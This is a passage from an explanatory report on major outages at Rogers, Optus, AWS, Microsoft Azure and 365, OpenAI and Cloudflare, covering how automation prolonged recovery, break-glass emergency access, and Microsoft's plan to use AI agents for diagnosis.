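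Some of the promised improvements add automation. ITPro's *Rogers Communication to invest C$10 billion in AI, oversight following outage* reported that the three-year investment would cover more network testing and using AI to make the network more reliable. Xona Partners found the capital spending largely unrelated to the outage, apart from C$261 million to separate the cores and the cost of some tools and laboratories. It welcomed Rogers's decision to automate parts of the change process, but advised the company to keep auditing the new tools so that they don't cause another outage.

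Separating the cores is the slowest repair. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, reported that it would take up to two years, and quoted Rogers's promise of "no fate-sharing between wireless and wireline networks" in routing, data centres and security systems. Xona Partners agreed that separation would stop a fault in one core from taking down both services, as long as Rogers does not make the same faulty upgrade to both at once. Rogers was also considering whether each core could back up the other. This could keep customers connected when one core fails, but the links between the cores would need careful design because a flood of routes might cross them.

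The work has taken longer than two years. In *Telecom*, a letter from the CRTC's secretary general, Morin (2024) noted that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the measures and ordered it to report on the separation by July 2025. After that report came in, Baggley (2025) recorded in *Telecom*, a letter from the regulator's staff, that work to strengthen the core would continue in 2026 and asked for another update. Rogers filed it on 10 July 2026. In the public summary, listed in CRTC's *General Information*, the company repeats that it has fully implemented everything Xona Partners recommended, but it does not make clear whether the cores are now separate or whether automatic rollback for lost access is finished. The rollback was an unfinished item among Rogers's own repairs, not one of the seven recommendations that Xona Partners addressed to the company.

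### Optus: when the limit itself cut the service

On 8 November 2023, the Australian carrier Optus had an outage that began much like the one at Rogers, with routers receiving far more routing information than expected. Unlike the Rogers routers, the Optus routers had a limit on how much they would accept.

The Optus outage started during a routine software upgrade at a North American internet exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company. The upgrade took Optus's usual source of routes out of service, so Optus received them from another Singtel router, and the changes spread through its network. *Optus Outage Origins (OOO, nasty)*, a message to an Australian mailing list (Worthington, 2023), reproduces the explanation that Optus gave to parliament. At around 4:05 a.m., about 90 routers reached default limits set by their manufacturer, Cisco, and isolated themselves to avoid an overload.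 An estimated 10.2 million customers lost service.

According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, chief executive Kelly Bayer Rosmarin said Optus had reviewed its risks in detail, but admitted that its team did not know about the failsafe that shut down the routers. Cisco replied that its equipment had "performed as configured".

A limit on routes does not guarantee service. A router that reaches its limit might raise an alarm, refuse the extra routes and carry on with those it has, or disconnect. Refusing routes can leave some destinations unreachable, which is usually better than losing them all. Disconnecting makes sense for a single router in trouble, because its neighbours can take over the traffic. At Optus, about 90 routers had the same limit and received the same flood of routes, so no neighbours were left to take over. Facebook's DNS servers had withdrawn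 from the internet together for much the same reason. Rogers now has limits too, but the published report does not describe what its routers do when they reach them.

The search for the cause also resembled the one at Rogers, although it was faster. According to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, engineers pursued six theories in parallel, including an attack and a fault in the login system. They rolled back the changes Optus had made that night, which didn't help because the trigger had come from outside the company. They eventually used logs and alerts to identify the exceeded limits, and at 10:21 am, more than six hours after the outage began, they found that resetting the routing connections restored service. Optus declared the outage over at 4 pm, after about 12 hours.

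That was less than half the time Rogers needed. Optus's routers had protected themselves from overload, and its engineers had the logs they needed by mid-morning, but the two outages differed in so many other ways that it is impossible to say how much either advantage mattered. The recovery still involved more than 100 devices at 14 sites. Engineers did part of the work remotely but had to visit several sites.

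iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that Optus had simulated losing its network in Western Australia but never the whole network. Some staff did carry backup SIM cards for other networks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*.

Rogers's radio masts stayed on after the core failed, so many customers' phones remained attached to them and did not look for another carrier's network to make an emergency call. Most of Optus's masts shut down automatically when they lost the core, but some 3G equipment stayed on, which was probably why some phones didn't switch, according to a government review. The Parliament of Australia reports that at least 2,697 emergency calls failed. An operator with a working management network could switch off such masts remotely. The review recommended that Australia require carriers to be able to reach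 and activate their network management tools when the core is down, and the government agreed in April 2024.

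## Amazon 2025 and Microsoft 2026: automation that blocked or spread recovery

Engineers at Facebook and Rogers lost hours because they could not reach their equipment. In several later outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, automation caused more of the delay. Programs broke things they could not repair, restarted servers that only lacked a connection, or shifted an overload onto working machines. More than once, engineers had to turn off some of the automation before service returned. Neither company blamed AI for any of these outages.

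### How an old plan erased an address

AWS rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. In the Northern Virginia region, customers and many of AWS's own services keep data in a database called DynamoDB, which their programs find by looking up its name in DNS. The addresses that DNS should return change often because DynamoDB uses a large fleet of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and only automation can update them often enough.

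AWS split the work between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly creates a new plan, which lists the load balancers behind each name and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactors carry out the plans by changing the records in AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run in different Availability Zones (separate parts of the region) so that updates continue if one Enactor fails. AWS gave them few dependencies so that they could help the system recover "in any scenario".

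Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied, then works through the list of names. It usually finishes while the check is still valid, but on the night of 19 October 2025 one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in this table are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | What happened | Plan in force for DynamoDB's regional name |
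|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than plan 9, and gets stuck retrying other names | 9 |
| 2 | The Planner writes plans 11 to 40 | 9 |
| 3 | A second Enactor quickly applies plan 40 to every name and starts a clean-up of old plans | 40 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's name and applies plan 10, relying on its earlier check | 10 |
| 5 | The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so much older than plan 40 | None; the address list is empty |
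| 6 | The Planner writes plan 41, but no Enactor can apply it | None |

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, any system that looked up DynamoDB's main domain name in the region got no address. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

Step 6 made the outage long. A wrong record would normally last only until the next plan was applied, but deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply an update. Having three Enactors did not help, and it made the fault possible, because the fault required one Enactor to overwrite a newer plan that another had just applied.

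A few simple checks could have prevented this. If the slow Enactor had compared the plan numbers again as part of each change, it would have found plan 40 in force and stopped. If the clean-up had kept any plan still in use, DynamoDB would have had out-of-date addresses for a short time, and many of them would probably have worked. Requiring a person's approval to publish an empty address list would have been better still, because nobody would have needed to foresee how the list might become empty. AWS promised to fix the race between the Enactors and to add protections against incorrect plans, but did not describe them.

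### Repair by hand, and a queue that would not shrink

Engineers identified DNS as the problem at 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. Some of their own tools had failed too. By 1:15 a.m. they had temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services to DynamoDB and repaired what AWS calls "key internal tooling", which let the rest of the recovery proceed. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

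Customers had trouble getting help in the meantime. Many could not sign in to AWS's management console until 1:25 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass the account lookup system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the lookup system responded with invalid data, so the support site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

The DNS records were repaired 157 minutes into the outage, which lasted 872 minutes in total. Most of the remaining delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. EC2 tracks its physical servers with management programs. Each program holds a lease on each of its servers and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired.

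When the database came back, the management programs tried to set up new leases with all these servers. There were so many servers that attempts timed out, and every timeout added more work to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

Suppose a management program can complete 100 leases a minute, divides its effort equally among all the servers waiting, and drops any attempt that takes more than ten minutes. With 500 servers waiting, it finishes them all in five minutes. With 5,000 waiting, they would all be ready after 50 minutes, but every attempt expires after ten, so the program starts again having achieved nothing. If someone feeds it the same 5,000 servers in groups of 500, it is done in 50 minutes. (These figures are invented, and AWS's programs surely share out their work less neatly.)

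AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation, so its engineers tried several remedies cautiously to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m. A written and tested procedure could have saved at most the 109 minutes between the DNS repair and the start of this remedy. AWS has promised to test the recovery process, which is more useful than only documenting it, because a procedure that nobody has tried at full scale may fail there.

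The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Until 10:36 a.m., customers could start machines but might wait a long time for a working network connection.

### Switching off the failover

Some of the new machines sat behind load balancers from the Network Load Balancer service. A separate system regularly tests the load balancers and the machines behind them, and removes any that fail from DNS. New machines failed the tests even when they were healthy, because their network settings had not arrived. The results kept switching between failure and success, so the system kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of whole Availability Zones.

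Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy load balancers back into service and, AWS reports, ended the extra connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 recovered. For those four and a half hours, a load balancer that had really failed might have stayed in service, but that risk was worth taking while false alarms were removing so much working equipment.

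Facebook's DNS servers and Optus's routers also followed rules that were safe for one machine to apply but disastrous when many applied them at once. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed tests. The limit would give engineers more time to turn off automatic failover, because it would do less damage in the meantime.

Other automation caused longer delays for fewer customers. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, replaces the machines in a customer's cluster if their login credentials expire without renewal. During the outage the credentials expired, the replacements could not start, and some clusters got stuck halfway through the change. Engineers acted at 6:45 a.m. to stop the backlog from growing, but did not free the last clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

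After the outage, AWS switched off the DNS Planner and the Enactors worldwide. Only one region had failed, but the race condition depended on timing and could have happened in another. AWS said it would fix the race condition and add the new protections before it turned the automation back on.

While the Planner and the Enactors are off, AWS has to find another way to add new capacity, steer traffic away from broken hardware and spread the load. It didn't explain how it managed this. For the same reason, any operator that wants to be able to switch off an AI agent needs to know which jobs the agent does, how long each can wait, and who can do the urgent ones by hand. DNS records can go without updates for a while as long as the machines they point to stay up, but an operator has much less time after switching off an agent that continually balances a nearly full network.

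### Azure in July 2026: a rollback tool that needed the broken link

Microsoft's Azure cloud region in the western US, West US, lost its connections to the outside world on 23 July 2026 for just under five hours, from 14:44 to 19:41 UTC, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*. Engineers were preparing to repair an optical device, part of the fibre equipment that connects a data centre to Microsoft's long-distance network. The Stack's *A network maintenance error separated an Azure West data center* explains that standard practice is to move traffic off the equipment first.

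A defect in the Microsoft software that works out which devices a repair will affect expanded one repair job from a single device to every optical device carrying traffic out of a particular data centre. Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft*, placed the bug in a "request conversion system", while the later review refers to "blast radius analysis", an estimate of how far the damage from a change could spread. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes long passages of the later review and goes through the causes one by one.

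A safety check was supposed to catch such mistakes by confirming that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths to the outside would stay up. But it looked at each device separately. If path A depends on one device and path B on another, isolating either device alone is safe because the other path remains. The check therefore approved isolating both devices, and the data centre lost both paths. The check's designers had never expected a single request to cover a whole data centre. A better check would remove all the requested devices from a model of the network at once, then look for a surviving path.

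The signs afterwards were misleading. Physical links and the routing connections between neighbouring devices looked healthy, and from outside, the trouble looked like a routing problem between Azure and other companies' networks. Engineers sensibly stopped all physical work in the region, but they could not connect the outage with the repair because the preparations for the repair had not succeeded. Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was missing from the list of recent changes because it had never been completed. Operators should log attempted and abandoned changes as well as finished ones, and this will matter more with AI agents, which may try several things before one works.

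Azure also had an automatic recovery system, which noticed the failed devices and repeatedly tried to restore them. It failed because it relied on the connection that the maintenance had cut to reach them. The same circular dependency had locked out the engineers at Rogers. The short review doesn't explain how people finally traced the fault to the optical repair, a gap that Surfing Complexity notes.

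### Two September outages with opposite lessons

Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two more outages, on 29 and 30 September 2026. The first affected the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use AI models, in the Sweden Central region. The cause was again ordinary software. A planned update cleared some caches during the busiest hours, and two further defects made most lookups bypass the caches. Requests to one supporting service rose to about 20 times their normal level and used up its network connections.

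Automated health tests made this much worse. They counted a server as healthy only if it could connect to the database. Servers with no free connections failed the test, and the automation restarted them. That left fewer servers to handle the traffic, so more of them failed. Engineers confirmed that the database was fine at 13:55 UTC, almost four hours after customers first noticed trouble.

Engineers tried changing the number of servers and adding computing power and memory, with little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health test so that it no longer needed a remote connection. The restarts stopped, and 18 minutes later the service had recovered. They did not find the source of the extra traffic until 16:30. People can therefore sometimes end an outage by stopping the automation that prolongs it, before they know what started it.

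On 30 September, Microsoft engineers had to reverse an earlier change as well as stop the automation. Microsoft had temporarily held back operating-system updates for some of its network gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to Azure. When the hold expired, many updates started within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from a shared control service, which the earlier change had slowed. Engineers paused further updates at 21:45 UTC, 75 minutes after the trouble began, but the control service stayed overloaded until 02:15, when they finished rolling back the change.

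Pausing the automation had helped cause this outage, because work built up during the pause and then arrived all at once. Turning automation back on needs as much care as turning it off. AWS's engineers took almost two and a half hours to lift their limits on requests, and Microsoft now intends to resume paused updates in stages.

The gateways for ExpressRoute, which provides private connections to Azure, recovered without help. Each had two copies, and the update was supposed to restart one at a time. The automation marked the first copy healthy before it had its settings and then restarted the second, so some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways loaded the last working settings from their own storage and reconnected. This automatic recovery worked while the control service was still having problems because the gateways already held the settings, whereas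 July's recovery system had to reach the failed devices over the network.

### Microsoft 365 in November: an overload that spread

Microsoft's largest outage of 2026 hit Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the chat and meeting service Teams. Microsoft says it lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Many customers had a shorter outage. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from internet providers, dates the collapse to about 17:35 and the first recovery to about 11:20, nearly 18 hours later. Tony Redmond, who writes about Exchange, reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that he also lost his email for nearly 18 hours.

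Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version of 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online's gateway servers used but standard Windows does not. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, called the problem "lock contention" in a shorter explanation on X. A lock lets only one task at a time use shared data. The more processor cores a server has, the more tasks can be waiting for the same lock. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July but tested the software on smaller servers with fewer cores, where the queues for the lock stayed short.

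Three conditions together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had removed nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams had switched from its own gateway to the one that Exchange used. Then North America reached its busiest time of day. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

When servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic to others. In another invented example, 100 gateway servers each become unresponsive above 95 requests a second. Maintenance takes out 14, and the other 86 share 8,000 requests a second, or about 93 each. If three more fail, the remaining 83 get about 96 each, over the limit, and every further failure increases the load on the rest. If the service had left the traffic where it was, the three failures would have affected about 3.5% of requests.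 Lamanna described the same process, in which redirected traffic made the problem more likely on the remaining servers. In the end, more than 80% of them were unresponsive.

Infoblox saw Exchange traffic fall first in Santiago and Chicago, then across most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes, and in London, Brazil and India by 17:52. An hour after the start, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain regional failures, but Lamanna acknowledged that these "did not stop the cascading failure".

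Redirecting traffic away from a failed server is the right response to a hardware fault, which stays with the server, but the wrong response to overload, which moves with the traffic. A region could instead accept redirected traffic only up to its spare capacity and refuse the rest, which engineers call load shedding. Deliberately refusing some customers who might have got through is hard to defend in a small incident, but in this one it might have kept email working for most of the world.

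Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps could switch to other routes, so they fared better than Exchange Online, which had no alternative. Infoblox saw normal daily traffic patterns for the services that could switch, although Microsoft lists them among those affected.

### Bringing the servers back

Finding the defect did not restore the service. Outlook and mail programs on phones kept trying to connect. Within an hour, Infoblox measured up to 68% more connection attempts than expected for the time of day, while responses had fallen to about 73% below the expected level. When a server came back, this traffic overwhelmed it and it stopped responding again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the load created by a fault keeps the system down after the fault is gone. AWS's lease system collapsed in the same way.

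Lamanna admitted that Microsoft's automated recovery processes "were not designed to restore service from this broad unresponsive state". Engineers applied a fix in large stages, some covering more than half of a region at a time.

A rough calculation shows why small stages might have failed. If connection attempts are 1.68 times normal and only 10% of the servers are back, each one gets nearly 17 times its usual number of attempts. With half the servers back, the figure is 3.4, and with all of them back, it is still 1.7. Attempts fell overnight, so the multiples were probably lower when the fix went out, though attempts jumped again as service returned.

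Operators are normally right to change a few machines first. Meta's staged release in March 2025, for example, confined a bad update to one data centre. In a metastable failure, however, repairing a few machines at a time hinders recovery, because each small group of repaired machines has to handle all the waiting requests. Operators can either repair many machines at once, which is risky if the fix is wrong, or limit incoming requests, as Rogers did when it restricted how fast phones could register. Limiting requests is safer, but only if the limit applies before requests reach the servers it protects and keeps working when those servers fail.

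### "Code Red" and the one-hour target

Microsoft responded with a "Code Red", an internal order that puts one problem ahead of everything else. Columbia University computer scientist Anish Agarwal explained that unrelated engineering projects stop and all available teams work on the problem (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). The details come from internal memos that Reuters reviewed (*Microsoft Declares ‘Code Red’ After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show*, Claims Journal, 2026). Microsoft said the outage was not related to cyber activity or AI agents.

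Amanda Silver, a vice president in charge of the core of Microsoft 365, wrote that engineers had worked in a "fog of war". They struggled to keep track of which theories they were testing and what they had decided. Diagnostic data was scattered across separate internal tracking systems, and the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats. Spread evenly over the outage, that is one message every eight seconds, too fast for anyone to follow while also thinking about lock contention.

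Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. Silver's memo sets out five streams of work focused on load shedding, keeping traffic within geographic areas and recovering faster. The company also plans to deploy AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems from system health data more quickly.

In an earlier memo, Jason Henderson, the president of the same division, set a different one-hour goal, which is to go from detecting the most urgent security problems to safely fixing them worldwide. He wrote that an urgent fix in another recent incident had taken five to six days to reach every server. The speed of rollout also matters in outages that require new software to fix.

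The argument for using agents is that they can do tedious work faster than tired people, such as searching many tracking systems, lining up events by time and comparing them with recent changes. An agent that only reads data can't delete anything, and engineers still choose the remedy. The agent could also keep the record of theories and decisions that Silver's responders lacked.

Microsoft's reviews of the September outages give some idea of how much time faster diagnosis could save. The outages were regional or partial, smaller than the worldwide incidents the target is meant for, but the reviews include detailed timelines.

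| Minutes | 29 September | 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| From first impact until teams were at work | 25 | 42 |
| Until engineers made or chose the right change | 312 | 163 |
| From then until recovery | 18 | 140 |
| Total | 355 | 345 |
| Total if the search had taken no time | 43 | 182 |

On 29 September, perfect diagnosis could have brought the outage under an hour. On 30 September, it would have cut the outage by almost half but still missed the target by two hours, because engineers took 80 minutes to start the rollback after choosing it and another 60 to complete it. In the 2025 AWS outage, engineers found the DNS fault in 50 minutes, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours. Slow diagnosis also delayed later stages of that recovery, but much of the time was spent clearing queues.

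An agent reading the same data could have gone wrong as the engineers did, and quickly produced a convincing explanation for the wrong conclusion. In July the links looked healthy and the repair may have been missing from the record. On 29 September, the available measurements did not clearly show that the servers had run out of connections. Several agents adding their own theories would not have made eleven chats full of people's theories easier to follow. Microsoft would get part of the benefit just by putting the data in one place, which helps both people and agents.

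The November failure also moved faster than most investigations can. Exchange traffic collapsed worldwide within about 20 minutes. After that, even with the right diagnosis, engineers still had to deal with the large number of waiting mail programs, so load shedding and better partitioning would probably have helped customers more than a faster diagnosis.

Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage*, is sceptical of the plan for other reasons, citing incidents at Meta and Amazon in which AI agents malfunctioned or people used them recklessly. Those incidents are a better argument against letting agents make changes than against letting them read logs. The article's other complaint, that Microsoft has laid off or pushed out thousands of workers over the past year, is more relevant, because only people who know the system can recognise when an agent's diagnosis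 is wrong. But the headline's suggestion that Microsoft thinks more AI "will do the trick" is unfair, since the plan consists largely of conventional engineering.

Microsoft could test the idea on its past outages. It could give an agent the data available at 10:28 UTC on 29 September, when engineers began to investigate, and measure how long the agent takes to point to the health test. The July outage would be a harder test because the agent could not rely on measurements that looked normal. Results from a few dozen such cases, including how often the agent was confidently wrong, would show whether Microsoft can rely on it to meet the one-hour target.

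The agents also have to be running when engineers need them. The September outage in Sweden disrupted a service that supplies AI models, and the November outage disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft hasn't said where its diagnostic agents will run. During the November outage, its engineers coordinated over Teams, which was also affected but stayed usable because it could switch away from the failing gateway. Exchange couldn't, and an agent that depended on that gateway would have been stuck on it too.

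## Break-glass access: Google's rules and the lockouts at OpenAI and Cloudflare

To switch off harmful automation, as the engineers at AWS and Microsoft did, people need permission to act directly on live systems, known as production. Some large companies have deliberately removed that permission for everyday work. They keep an exception for emergencies called break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. OpenAI in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 learned during outages that their emergency access was missing or too limited.

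### Why Google removed direct access

*Zero Touch Prod*, by the Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes how direct access to production can go wrong. An engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster that carries no traffic, but she mistypes the cluster's name or pastes the command into the wrong window. Another writes a quick script to delete old data, but a mistake in it deletes other data on every machine. An attacker with a stolen password could cause the same damage on purpose. Google requires every change to production to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited break-glass route.

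The software check often runs in a proxy, a program that sits between engineers and servers. Google has one called the Tool Proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a running job types the proxy's name in front of her usual command. The proxy logs the request, checks that she belongs to the right group, and waits for someone in a second group to approve. Then it runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse direct connections except in an emergency.

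Google studied a sample of its postmortems and estimated that these rules could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it considered. Czapiński and Wolafka said the savings were much larger than the cost of adopting the rules, but published neither figure. They also did not mention subtracting anything for outages that would last longer because engineers had lost direct access.

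Their other argument is a calculation. A healthy on-call rota needs 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ = 1.4% for one team, and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ = 75% for all of them.

A large company should therefore expect these mistakes. But if each team can reach only its own service, the risk to any one service is still 1.4%. The calculation better supports restricting access to systems that hundreds of people can break, such as a shared backbone.

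Google's *Emergency Response* describes an automation failure during a test. A program received two requests to decommission the same small server site. On the second request, it got back an empty list of machines and passed it to a database, which treated the empty list as "all". The automation began wiping the disks of the machines at every such site in the world. When alarms went off, engineers disabled all of their team's automation and moved traffic to larger sites in less than an hour. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days and was largely manual. Both the rerouting and the rebuilding depended on the engineers' power to stop the automation and work around it.

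### Breaking the glass when nobody can log in

An outage can take down the login service itself. In March 2020, a failure in the service that checks permissions disrupted many of Google's cloud products for three and a half hours (Google Cloud, 2020). That December, a bug in automated quota management disrupted the service that identifies Google's users. Gmail, YouTube and other services were down for 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. IT World Canada reported that Google promised to stop its quota automation from making global changes so quickly.

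Suppose the small carrier with routers in Alder, Birch and Cedar has the same problem. At 2 a.m. its automation pushes a bad setting that stops the central login server, then starts misrouting Cedar's traffic. Nobody can log in to stop it. The procedure below draws mainly on *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on security and reliability. The times and the details of the carrier are invented.

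1. The on-call engineer declares an emergency. Barrett and colleagues would generally give this right only to the reliability engineers responsible for keeping the service up.
2. She proves her identity without the login server. The carrier gave her a hardware key months ago, and the Cedar router checks it against a list in its own memory. She also has to be in the right place, because the router accepts emergency connections only from a locked room in Alder. Google calls such places "panic rooms".
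3. A colleague approves her request by phone. If no approver or approval system is available, Czapiński and Wolafka would let her go ahead alone after giving a reason, which should alert the security staff.
4. The router lets her in for four hours. After that she has to ask again.
5. The router records every command. It can't reach the usual log server, so it keeps the record locally and sends it later.
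6. The other administrators get a text message the moment she logs in. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends a high-priority alert for any login to an emergency account, and for any change to its password or role.
7. She stops the automation, restores the login server's old setting and closes the emergency session.
8. At the next weekly meeting her team goes through the log. Teammates know the work well enough to notice an odd command. If people keep breaking the glass for the same job, the carrier needs a proper tool for it.
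9. The carrier tests the whole route every quarter. Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities, recommends a test every 30 to 90 days that also checks whether the alerts arrive.

Step 2 can fail if the credential expires during the outage, which is why Google warns that a short-lived credential can be a "time bomb". Security teams like credentials that expire quickly because a stolen one soon becomes useless. If the carrier issues new credentials on a fixed schedule, an outage may begin just before the next renewal. To be safe, a credential has to last at least as long as the renewal interval plus the longest outage the carrier expects. With daily renewal and an outage as long as Rogers's 26 hours, that is 24 + 26 = 50 hours. Renewing every four hours would reduce this to 30 hours, so a carrier can recover some of the lost security by renewing more often.

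Staff also need to be able to reach the recovery hardware. In 2012, an announcement about a new Wi-Fi password sent thousands of Google employees to an internal password manager, which failed under the load. It had run for five years without failing, and the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it. Restarting it required smart cards that some staff could not get without the password manager. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the recovery ultimately required a power drill.

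Google has used its panic rooms in a real outage. One Friday, a change to its anti-abuse software made almost all of its public systems crash repeatedly. Some on-call engineers thought the office network had failed and moved to the panic rooms. The engineer who had made the change happened to be watching the company's live chat, and so was able to reverse the change within five minutes, before the others had worked out what was wrong. Google concluded that its backup tools had worked well, but that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

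### OpenAI: the right passwords and no way through

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's programming interface failed for up to four hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI runs these services on hundreds of clusters of machines managed by a widely used program called Kubernetes. Each cluster's control plane includes API servers, which receive every administrative command. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new monitoring service. The company's AI models did not contribute to it.

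The monitoring service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the API servers, and the cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. OpenAI did not publish the cluster sizes, but a cluster of 3,000 machines, for example, would put 900 times as much load on its API servers as a test cluster of 100. This is why the service passed its test and then overwhelmed most of the large clusters.

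Programs in the clusters also relied on the control plane for DNS, which they used to find each other. Stored DNS answers kept them working for up to 20 minutes, which gave the rollout time to spread before anything visibly broke.

Engineers got an alert at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute customers began to notice trouble. They only needed to delete the monitoring service, but the command to delete it had to go through the API servers that the service had overloaded. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after engineers identified the cause, and the last recovered after 262 minutes.

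The engineers tried three ways to regain control at the same time. They shrank the clusters, which is especially effective when load grows with the square of the number of machines, because halving the machines then cuts the load to a quarter. They blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and they gave the API servers more computing power. OpenAI reports that these steps together eventually restored enough control to remove the service, but does not say which helped most. Some clusters then needed more manual work because so many programs were trying to download what they needed at once.

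OpenAI's engineers could prove who they were, but their commands had to compete with requests from thousands of machines, much as Google's repair tools competed with customers' traffic in 2019. An emergency account alone would not have solved this problem. The engineers needed reserved capacity, such as a separate entrance to the API servers that accepts only emergency commands and has its own share of processing power.

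OpenAI acknowledged that it had no break-glass mechanism and promised one that would work "in any circumstances". No single design can guarantee that, and OpenAI did not describe one. Two of its other promises may matter just as much. One was to make services less dependent on the control plane for finding each other, which would give engineers more time. The other was to roll out bad changes on purpose to check that its systems catch and reverse them.

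### Cloudflare: protected by the network that had failed

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for websites around the world. It protects its own internal tools with the same security products it sells, so an outage of its network can also lock out the people who have to repair it.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. The file doubled in size and crashed the software that handles customers' traffic by exceeding a fixed limit. The model did not cause the failure. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that automation built a new file every five minutes, sometimes a good one and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page,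 which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence.

Several controls failed along with the traffic:

| Control | Who uses it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff and customers, to log in to internal applications | Most new logins failed until 13:05 UTC; people already logged in were unaffected |
| Turnstile | Websites, to check that a visitor is human | Did not load |
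| Dashboard | Customers, to change their Cloudflare settings | Mostly working, but its login page needed Turnstile, so most customers could not get in |

Customers who wanted to route their websites around Cloudflare had to change their settings through Cloudflare itself. Only those who were already logged in or had an API token could do so.

At 13:05, about an hour and a half after the first errors, engineers made Access and a storage service it depended on bypass the latest version of the failing software, and logins began to work again. The engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had installed an old, good one worldwide by 14:30. The dashboard failed again from 14:40 to 15:30 because a backlog of people tried to log in at once. An emergency login system therefore needs enough capacity for everyone who was locked out, or a way to let the most important people in first.

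Cloudflare promised in its list of repairs to add more kill switches, which turn off a feature across the whole network. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, one of its existing kill switches caused an outage. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered security hole when an internal testing tool interfered, so they followed the standard procedure and used the switch to turn the tool off. They had used this switch successfully before, but never on a rule of this type, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that websites accounting for about 28% of its web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

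The change and its reversal each took about a minute to reach the network, so most of those 25 minutes went on finding the fault and issuing the reversal. An operator that relies on a kill switch needs to test it on every kind of thing the switch might have to stop.

### What Cloudflare promised and what it finished

On 19 December Cloudflare published a repair plan, *Code Orange: Fail Small* (2025). The company admitted that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies had slowed them further. It promised to release configuration changes gradually, make software fail less destructively, and overhaul its break-glass procedures. It also promised to remove circular dependencies or let engineers bypass them quickly, and to hold exercises more often. Cloudflare expected to have emergency access for the right people in place by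 the end of March 2026, but said the work on circular dependencies would never really end because every new product can create more.

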